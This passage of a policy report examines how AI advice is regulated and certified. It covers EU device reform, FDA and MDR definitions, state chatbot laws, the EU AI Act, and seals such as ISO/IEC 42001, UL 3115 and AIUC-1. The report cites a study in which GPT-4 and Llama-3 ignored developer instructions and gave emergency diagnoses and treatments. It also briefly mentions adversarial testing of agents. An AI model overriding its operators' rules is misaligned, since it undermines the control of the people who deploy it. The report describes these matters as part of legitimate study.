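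After PIP, the European Parliament considered taking approval of the riskiest devices away from notified bodies. Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, the German member in charge of the bill, proposed that a central authority approve them before sale. Citeline's *EU Parliament’s Public Health Committee Debates Device Reform Proposal* reported that her colleagues on the health committee were split in an April 2013 debate. That September, the committee settled on extra scrutiny for some high-risk devices. The head of the manufacturers' association called the compromise "PMA in disguise", meaning American-style premarket approval, according to Citeline's *EU Parliament Panel OKs Pre-Market Review Process Derided By Industry*.

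The Medical Device Regulation, which Parliament and the member states adopted in 2017, left notified bodies in charge of certificates. For certain high-risk devices, mostly class III implants, a panel of independent experts can now review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence, but the panel's opinion is not binding. The regulation also made surprise audits compulsory and required more clinical data from manufacturers. It made it harder for them to rely on the results of a competitor's similar device, an argument like the one used in the American 510(k) process.

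The most important change was to accreditation. Every notified body had to apply again for its designation, and inspectors from the European Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing it. This was a sensible response to the fake hip because it raised the standard of the weakest certifiers or removed them. But it took time, and some notified bodies didn't apply. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified. They had to reassess thousands of older devices under the new rules while reviewing new ones.

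By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Without a change in the law, many older devices would have lost market access in May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. Citeline's *EU Gives Final Thumbs Up To Altering Transition Deadlines* described the measure as a response to a crisis. The extension kept many of the weak certificates that the regulation was meant to replace in force for years longer than planned.

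Delays continued after the extension. In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, Gemmell (2026) blames a shortage of notified bodies for backlogs and says slow assessments and high costs have affected patients' access to some devices. Gemmell works for InnoScot Health, which helps Scottish health workers turn ideas into products, so she sees the problem from the applicant's side. The Commission's own evaluation also found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

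Europe's experience suggests that private certification can grow with demand more easily than a government agency, as its advocates often expect, only if public authorities can vet the certifiers quickly enough. A shortage of certifiers also weakens the threat of losing accreditation, because when an authority removes a careless notified body, all of that body's customers have to wait behind another body's existing customers.

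### The reform on the table in December 2026

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the regulation. The proposal's stated purpose, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025), is to reduce the burden on manufacturers. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the changes that have attracted the most comment. Certificates would no longer need renewal every five years, some devices would move to a lower risk class, breakthrough products would get their own routes, and notified bodies would have to follow predictable timetables.

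The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups, supported the proposal by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions. Its opinion, EESC (2026), cites persistent difficulties in applying the current rules.

Germany's association of testing companies, the TÜV-Verband, opposes much of the reform. In *Medizinprodukte*, it warned that the changes would largely abolish unannounced audits and reduce other checks. The association's members, including TÜV Rheinland, sell those audits, so it has a commercial reason to defend the current system. But it is right about the value of surprise visits, as TÜV Rheinland's eight scheduled visits to PIP show.

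The Commission wants notified bodies to concentrate on the products and companies that pose the greatest risk. To do that, they need to know where the problems are. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group for notified bodies has asked for access to Eudamed, the EU's device database. At PIP, surgeons' reports of ruptures would have been the obvious reason for an unscheduled visit.

The reform was still not law on 5 December 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) had reported in November that Parliament would vote on it in December. The health committee voted on 3 December, and Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* described the committee's position as a move towards simpler approval. The TÜV-Verband said the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety,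 and objected to fewer independent checks and to exemptions from the EU's AI Act. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before any changes can take effect.

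## Which laws already govern advice from an AI assistant?

An artificial hip has a clear intended purpose, but an assistant that answers questions about chest pain, tax and Roman history does not. Even ChatGPT Health is hard to classify. It uses health records that users upload and offers to help them understand test results, but OpenAI's January 2026 announcement, quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If that statement is enough to keep ChatGPT Health outside medical device law, no agency has to examine it before people ask it whether they are having a heart attack.

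### The maker's purpose decides

In American law, a machine or similar article is a device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, treatment or prevention. The intent must be the firm's, but officials can infer it from more than the label. Under the federal rule, printed in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), evidence of "objective intent" can come from advertising, the product's design or how the firm distributes it. The rule's examples include a firm that knows people use its product for a purpose for which it is neither labeled nor advertised.

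The rule makes an exception for devices already lawfully on the market. Such a device does not gain a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it in a new way. A chatbot that has never been through the device system can't rely on that exception. Even so, a maker's knowledge of how people use its chatbot only *may* show intent, and the FDA would have to choose to rely on it.

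The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives more weight to what the manufacturer says. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment, as stated in the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in a healthcare setting. In *Qualification of medical devices*, the Norwegian Medical Products Agency likewise tells firms that they should base the decision on the manufacturer's stated purpose. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* applies this reasoning to ChatGPT and concludes that the software does not become a device just because it can answer medical questions or because somebody other than the manufacturer uses it for medicine.

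The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach in 2012, in a case about equipment that recorded electrical signals from the brain. The manufacturer, BioSemi, said the equipment was not for medical use, and a competitor argued that it needed a CE mark anyway. The court held that equipment for studying the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

A disclaimer therefore protects a firm more in Europe than in America, although a European firm that advertises help with diagnosis can't disclaim that use in the small print. Tying the law to a product's intended purpose makes sense, because otherwise a household torch would become a medical device whenever a parent used it to look down a child's throat. The test suits an AI assistant less well, because an assistant, unlike a torch, can discuss the child's symptoms.

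Developers who claim a medical purpose for their software can seek approval. In Europe, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it is class III if those decisions could cause death, so an assistant sold for triage would need certification from a notified body. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Prof. Valmed, which in 2025 became the first product based on a large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) to get a CE mark as a class IIb device. It uses a version of ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature, which is a much narrower task than answering any question the public asks.

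### What the FDA's guidance covers

Congress removed some health software from the US legal definition of a medical device in 2016. The FDA revised its guidance on two of those exclusions on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of that size.

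The first exclusion is for software that helps professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, sets out four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor;
- it works with medical information, such as symptoms, records and clinical guidelines;
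- it makes recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

An assistant talking to the public fails the third condition. The FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. It also says software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. For example, software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble for a doctor can escape enforcement, but software that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours can't. The 2026 revision is more lenient on software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device law against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

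The FDA may also take no action against software that meets the definition of a device. Under its 2022 policy on medical apps, the agency did not intend to pursue simple symptom checkers that worked from a checklist and advised users when to see a doctor.

The second exclusion is for wellness software, such as an app that coaches people through breathing exercises. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product loses this status if its advertising, interface or functions refer to specific diseases or give guidance on treatment. The product may suggest that a user see a professional, but without naming a disease. An assistant that tells someone their chest pain sounds like indigestion goes well beyond what the exclusion allows.

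The FDA has sometimes rejected a company's claim that a feature is a wellness feature. For example, in July 2025 it warned WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, that a feature estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised device. The 2026 guidance now allows some blood pressure estimates as wellness features, which brings the agency closer to the position of companies like WHOOP.

Read literally, the guidance would treat much of what assistants tell patients as a device function, if the FDA attributed that use to the developer. The agency is still deciding what to do about generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how to assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on a "competency-based" review before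 sale. The paper is not guidance, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA has left open whether existing law would allow the paper's ideas.

More than 500 comments followed, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It also asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. The Chamber's members include companies that make general-purpose models, and these companies would gain most from that limit. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported in November that the agency still planned to develop its policy.

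### Can instructions keep a model outside device law?

A developer could try to stay outside device law by instructing its model to give only advice that the exclusions allow. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tests whether this works, using 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. The model could therefore support a professional's judgement but not replace it, and it was not to give specific directives, especially in an emergency. In a second version of the test, they added 48 examples of permitted and forbidden outputs, copied from the FDA's guidance before its 2026 revision.

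Each model then received three requests in turn. The first was about preventive care and the second about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose. The third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran this sequence five times in each of five medical specialties, so each figure below is based on 25 answers.

| Share of answers that were device-like | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
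|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The zeros for Llama-3 under "rules only" slightly understate how often it gave device-like advice, because in some runs it began to give such advice on preventive care and then replaced the text with an apology. In the emergency scenarios, GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment every time without being tricked into it, even though it was explicitly told not to.

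A device-like answer can still be good advice. GPT-4 recommended naloxone for an opioid overdose. Bystanders are supposed to give naloxone in that situation, but a model that followed its instructions would have withheld the advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples of Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and an overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

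The experiment tested two models that their developers replaced long ago, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The researchers also acknowledge that different wording might have worked. But the FDA still treats urgent advice as a device function, so the part of the guidance it relaxed doesn't affect the result that matters most for chest pain.

### Should chatbots need approval as devices?

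Stephen Gilbert of TU Dresden and four co-authors argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that an AI model that takes part in medical decisions is a medical device and that regulators should treat it as one. Their summary, in DiMe's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), describes people asking ChatGPT about new symptoms and seeking something like therapy from it. TU Dresden (2023) quotes Gilbert's view that chatbots of the time lacked bias control, explainability, oversight, validation and transparency. The paper also described how developers could build tools that regulators might approve, and did not call for a ban. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025), which Gilbert co-wrote, extends the argument to chatbots that behave like therapists and cites documented harms, including suicides.

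Gilbert's argument goes too far as an account of European law. A few months before the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, took a different position in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It wrote that general-purpose models are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers make no medical claims, but that a model someone adapts or advertises for medicine probably is one. Gilbert's argument is more persuasive as a proposal to change the law, because a wrong answer about chest pain is just as dangerous whatever the developer intended the product to do.

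The argument is stronger under American law. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, students writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, apply the "objective intent" rule to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots about their health, and Martin and Peile treat the lack of guardrails against diagnosis as a feature of the product's design. The second point is weak, because failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. The word "Health" in the product's name and its invitation to upload medical records are better evidence of intent.

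Experts also disagree about how much disclaimers should count. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop that the MHRA held in February 2026 for regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives. The delegates thought that a product's actual functions and risks should matter more than a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice". They also considered "You have this disease" to be medical advice, but not "You may have this disease". That distinction would be a poor legal test, because a developer could avoid it by training its model to add "may". The MHRA stresses that the delegates' views are not its policy.

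Numan, a company at the workshop, presents its health coach as a wellness tool and asked when explaining customers' blood tests would make it a medical device. If a company like Numan restricts its tool to follow the rules, users can take the same question to a general-purpose assistant that answers freely. The delegates concluded that unregulated models should stop giving medical advice. That would protect people from bad answers but also take good answers away from people who can't reach a doctor, and the delegates measured neither effect.

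Regulators would have trouble approving general-purpose assistants even if they wanted to. The FDA normally authorises a device for a specific use, but a general model isn't limited to one. Weissman and colleagues suggest a new route to authorisation for "generalized" decision support but concede that nobody knows the best way to assess such a system. They mention the option of approving the firm instead of each product, which would leave less certainty that any particular product was safe.

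Approval would not guarantee strong evidence either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. About a quarter of the devices had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

### Lawyers, investment advisers and DoNotPay

In law and finance, American rules mostly regulate the adviser. Every state allows only licensed people to practise law. Under the usual distinction, anyone may explain what the law is, but only a lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. AI assistants often do both in the same answer.

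Courts ruled on legal software long before ChatGPT. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts, amounted to the unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature quickly amended the law so that software does not count as legal practice if it clearly states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice, and an appeals court then set the ruling aside. The disclaimer works in Texas because the legislature gave it legal effect. In 2007, however, a federal appeals court in California held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence, because the software chose which legal exemptions a debtor should claim.

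The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who are in the business of advising others about securities for pay, and requires them to act in their clients' best interests. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that the Act did not cover the publisher of an investment newsletter, because the newsletter gave every subscriber the same advice. An AI assistant that picks funds for one user's retirement has a weaker claim to that exemption. Its developer could still argue that a monthly subscription to a general-purpose assistant is not a payment for investment advice.

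A consumer protection agency can act without settling any of these questions, as the FTC did with DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of the chatbot's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC finalised the order in early 2025.

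The FTC's case was based on the advertising, so the agency did not have to prove that any particular answer was wrong. This approach is useful against start-ups that make bold claims about their products. The agency has much less evidence to use against a developer that promises nothing, and the approach is also weaker against a large company whose assistant reminds users that it can make mistakes.

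### State laws on therapy and companionship

Since 2025, several states have passed laws aimed specifically at chatbots. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients in their place. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so whether it applies to a product depends partly on how the developer describes it. Nevada's 2025 law bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

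Since January 2026, California has barred developers from using titles, letters or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is providing an AI system's advice. The ban covers what the system tells users as well as its advertising, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. It would apply to a chatbot that introduced itself as a cardiologist, but not to one that gave bad medical advice without claiming to be a doctor.

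New York and California have specific laws for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear in at least some circumstances that the companion is not human. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

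California's definition, the more important innovation, covers systems that are capable of meeting a person's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. A general-purpose assistant could qualify even if its developer never advertised it as a friend. A legislature could also define medical advice by capability, but it would then have to decide how to treat search engines and encyclopedias.

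Martin and Peile count more than 200 state laws across 48 states, most of them narrow and concerned with transparency, consumer protection or child safety. Some may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whatever purpose the developers claim for them. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power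 to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties target large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They might lead a developer to find out that its model handles emergencies badly, but they set no standard for the accuracy of medical or legal advice.

The act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems come closer to governing advice. They require risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, and they apply to systems for triaging emergency patients and to many AI medical devices. Here too, whether the rules cover a system depends largely on its purpose.

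The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates that month.

### What agencies can do now

Agencies can demand information before they have proved any violation, whereas a private certifier sees only what a developer agrees to show it. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC did not need an AI law because it relied on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

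Regulators' powers to punish vary more. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under its general statute, though it can if the company later breaks an order like DoNotPay's. State agencies can fine companies under some of the newer chatbot laws. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The FDA can order changes to a product or seek to remove it, but only if the agency is willing to treat the product as a medical device.

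None of these agencies routinely approves a general-purpose assistant's advice before release. The main exception is a product whose developer claims a medical purpose, which gives developers a reason to claim less than their products can do. This exception also makes a seal for medical advice harder to sell, because a developer that advertised one would give regulators evidence of a medical purpose and could bring its assistant under the device laws its disclaimer was meant to avoid.

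## What do the seals now offered for AI check?

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. It does not cover whether their assistants give good answers. Other schemes come closer to testing a product, but most of their known holders sell narrower products, such as software that plans a data centre's energy use.

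### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the company

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body whose members are national standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI risks. Companies pay outside certifiers to audit them, and ISO itself does not certify anyone.

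Those companies decide much of what the auditor will look at. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), who work for the American certifier Schellman, describe the process in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*. A company first names the AI systems it wants the certificate to cover. It assesses how those systems could affect people, lists the risks in a register and decides what to do about each one. Then it chooses controls from the standard's annex and justifies its choice in writing. Google Cloud writes in *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

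An auditor can confirm, for example, that a developer has listed "dangerous advice about chest pain" in its register, put someone in charge of that risk and tested every new model. But the standard sets no limit on the share of heart attacks an assistant may miss, so two developers with very different error rates could both pass. The Certification Working Group criticised earlier management standards for a similar gap.

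The rules for certifiers are more demanding. In July 2025 ISO published a companion standard for them, ISO/IEC 42006. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of its requirements. Certifiers may not sell clients advice on AI management or carry out their internal audits. They must calculate how long an audit should take and may not shorten it, which leaves them less room to compete on speed. If a client withholds source code or other confidential material the auditors need, the audit can't go ahead. Auditors must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system responsible. If an AI repeatedly misses emergencies, they should therefore at least question the developer's procedures.

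A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full audit before renewal. It must include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Clients may not put the certifier's mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product itself has passed. A developer that displayed the mark beside its assistant's medical answers would therefore break the scheme's rules.

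Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate that January. Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. OpenAI's management system covers its consumer and business products and its models, according to its *Security & privacy*. Google's certificate includes the Gemini app, and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a certificate covering its workplace assistant, Amazon Q Business.

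Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's latest audit found no breaches of the standard and suggested no improvements. AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, also had no findings. These results don't show how often Copilot is wrong, and they could mean either that the companies manage AI well or that the audits are easy to pass.

### UL 3115: a seal for one version and one use

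UL Solutions, the listed company that now owns the UL mark, offers a seal for products. It launched its AI certification service in November 2025, just after publishing UL 3115, an "outline of investigation" for AI-based products (UL Solutions, 2025). The company writes such outlines, which are sets of criteria, for technologies that have no UL standard yet. It can update them quickly, but it also sells the certificates based on them, whereas UL's non-profit standards body writes the full standards.

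UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* mentions products as varied as circuit breakers, heating controls and customer service applications built on large language models. An evaluation starts by defining the product's intended use. UL Solutions then reviews evidence on matters such as reliability, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and whether a person can override the system.

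It is less clear how much testing UL Solutions does itself. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), a May interview, chief scientist Robert Slone said the company was delivering the service "entirely through document review" and doing no physical testing. He also said "we test how a system responds under different conditions".

UL Solutions' account of its evaluation of Qcells, whose software proposes energy plans for data centres, helps explain the apparent contradiction. According to *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*, the evaluators compared Qcells' documents with the requirements and audited whether staff followed the documented procedures. They also watched demonstrations of the software, including some of how it behaved when something went wrong. The work included stress tests, and Qcells performed at least some of the testing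 itself. The evaluation therefore went beyond reviewing paperwork, but it differed from UL's safety testing of clock radios, which UL engineers tried to break in UL's own laboratory.

Qcells and Omniconn, which makes a platform for running smart buildings, received the first two certificates in March 2026. Operators have to approve Qcells' energy plans before the plans affect any equipment, so a trained person has a chance to notice a bad one. Someone alone at home who asks an assistant about chest pain has no trained person there to review the advice.

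Slone said the certificate shows that a product met the requirements at one point in time, for a specific version and use case, and that UL Solutions expects to monitor and recertify products as they change. He also said the company's role is "not to declare AI 'safe' in a broad sense". Yet the company calls the seal the "UL Mark for AI Safety", which a shopper could easily take to mean more than Slone does.

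UL Solutions also sells advice on AI development, and it lists "remediation support" as a stage of a UL 3115 evaluation. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier could not sell AI management advice to a company it was certifying. UL Solutions already follows a similar rule for medical devices, where it says it cannot act as a consultant to its notified body customers.

### AIUC-1: adversarial tests of an agent

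AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI system tells people. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the standard in 2025 for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. It has 51 requirements, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. They cover invented answers, leaks of private data, attempts to trick the agent and harmful outputs, including "high-risk advice".

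Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, and describes four stages:

1. A gap assessment establishes what the agent does and which safeguards are missing.
2. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live system with simulated conversations, many of them modelled on real incidents.
4. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent passes.

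The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which provide far more direct evidence about behaviour than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. But Limebear gives only the number of tests, not how many the agents failed, and thousands of tests for data leaks would not show whether the agents give good medical advice. The audit report has a full breakdown of the results, so a business buyer should ask to see it. ElevenLabs also helped shape the standard's requirements for voice agents, so it isn't a neutral judge of how demanding they are.

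Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified a voice agent built on ElevenLabs' platform in four weeks, and configuring the tests took under two hours of engineering time. ElevenLabs says companies that use its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. This could simply avoid testing the same safeguards twice, but an agent's instructions and data also affect what it says, and those differ between customers.

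In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", so vendors decide which of their products to submit. He also objects that vendors choose their own auditors, and that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. By contrast, an outside accreditation body supervises the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

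Zeltser warns that some of AIUC-1's safety requirements involve judgement, and that a company may be able to satisfy them with documents alone. The safety requirements include the rules on high-risk advice, so a buyer can't assume that an AIUC-1 certificate means somebody tested the agent's answers about chest pain.

The scheme is growing. Sensiba, an accounting firm recently made a provisional auditor, names five others, including Schellman, BDO and Grant Thornton. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Alliance, a non-profit with a public registry of technology providers' security credentials, began recognising AIUC-1 in July 2026. Holders include UiPath, which automates office work, and Ada, which sells customer service agents. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Fieldguide, whose agents help auditors,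 is also certified. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported in November that BlackLine's financial software had passed too. In October it had reported that AIUC was working with the American accountants' professional body on a broader review of AI business risks, which could give AIUC's work some of the outside authority that Zeltser finds missing.

### Seals for health AI

Few hospitals can afford to test every AI product vendors offer them. The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include the Mayo Clinic, Stanford, Microsoft and Google, wanted to share the testing. In a 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nigam Shah and colleagues, several of them coalition leaders, proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". These laboratories could evaluate developers' products on data from several hospitals, and small hospitals could use the results.

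Republican members of Congress objected that year that the plan could favour large firms. Some of the likely hosts and backers of the laboratories develop health AI themselves, so a start-up might have to show its product to a competitor and pay for the review. The coalition's draft rules would have made laboratories disclose conflicts of interest with developers, but disclosure would not help a start-up much if hospitals refused to buy anything without a laboratory's approval. While the laboratories remain optional, a start-up can take its own evidence straight to a hospital. A compulsory role for the laboratories became less likely in 2025, when the Trump administration's health officials distanced themselves from the coalition.

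Other health schemes assess organisations. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the coalition in September 2025 and said a voluntary certification would follow. Under the guidance, hospitals should make clear who is responsible for AI, protect patients' data, monitor the tools they use, report safety problems and train staff. URAC, another non-profit accreditor, launched its own AI accreditation the same month, with separate versions for developers and for organisations that use AI. Applicants pay a fee, and URAC's accreditations usually last three years.

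A hospital with either seal should be less likely to give its nurses a poor triage tool, but neither seal covers the AI assistant on a patient's own phone.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

A public agency can own a seal and leave the testing to private firms. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) designed the US Cyber Trust Mark that way in 2024. The mark is for wireless consumer products that connect to the internet, such as baby monitors and smart locks. Manufacturers apply voluntarily and cover the cost. A laboratory tests the product against criteria based on federal cybersecurity guidance, and a private label administrator decides whether it may carry the mark. A lead administrator coordinates the other administrators and recommends how often the label should be renewed for each type of product.

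The FCC first chose UL Solutions as lead administrator, but paused the programme in June 2025 because of UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, according to Neenan (2026). Another administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew in August, and UL Solutions stepped down on 19 December. In April 2026 the FCC replaced UL Solutions with the ioXt Alliance, an industry group for the security of connected devices (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). The FCC said at the time that it and ioXt still had to finalise how the programme would work.

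Two years after the FCC adopted its rules, the mark still wasn't fully in operation. Because the mark is publicly owned, the FCC had the power to question a certifier's foreign ties, but a dispute over one company could also hold up the whole scheme. Even when it is running, the mark will cover only the security of a device, so a smart speaker could earn it and still give terrible advice about chest pain.

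### Does any assistant have a seal for its advice?

None of the leading general-purpose assistants appears to carry a seal that vouches for the quality of its advice. Their developers' own lists of credentials are good evidence of this, because a company with such a seal would have good reason to advertise it. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, covers ten business and government products. The audits it lists all concern security and privacy, even for ChatGPT for Healthcare. A hospital can learn from them how well OpenAI protects patients' records, but not whether the product would recognise diabetic ketoacidosis.

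Anthropic's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), lists ISO/IEC 42001 but not AIUC-1. That is weaker evidence, because companies choose what to add to their entries. The nearest thing to a seal for medical advice is still the CE mark on Prof. Valmed, which is not a general-purpose assistant.

| Scheme | Who wrote the standard | Who checks | Who pays | What they check | How long it lasts | Who holds it |
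|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the IEC | Accredited certifiers such as Schellman | The company | How the company manages AI | Three years, with annual audits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS |
| UL 3115 | UL Solutions | UL Solutions | The applicant | Documents, procedures and some demonstrations | Tied to one version and use; recertification expected | Qcells, Omniconn |
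| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AIUC tests; an outside auditor reviews | The vendor | One agent's behaviour and safeguards | 12 months, with quarterly tests | ElevenLabs, UiPath, Ada, Fieldguide, BlackLine |
| URAC and Joint Commission | Each accreditor; the Coalition for Health AI worked on the Joint Commission's guidance | The accreditor | The applicant | How an organisation develops or uses health AI | Usually three years at URAC | Meant for hospitals and, at URAC, developers |
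| US Cyber Trust Mark | The FCC, using federal guidance | Private laboratories and label administrators | The manufacturer | A connected device's cybersecurity | Varies by type of product | Programme still unfinished in April 2026 |

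## How do new AI laws and bills divide the work between private verifiers and agencies?

No government licenses the companies behind seals such as AIUC-1 to check AI. But in 2026, Connecticut and California passed laws under which a state agency will approve independent verification organisations (IVOs), and members of Congress proposed national versions. The laws and bills differ on whether a developer must hire a verifier, who decides how much risk is acceptable, and whether an agency can stop a release.

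### Regulatory markets

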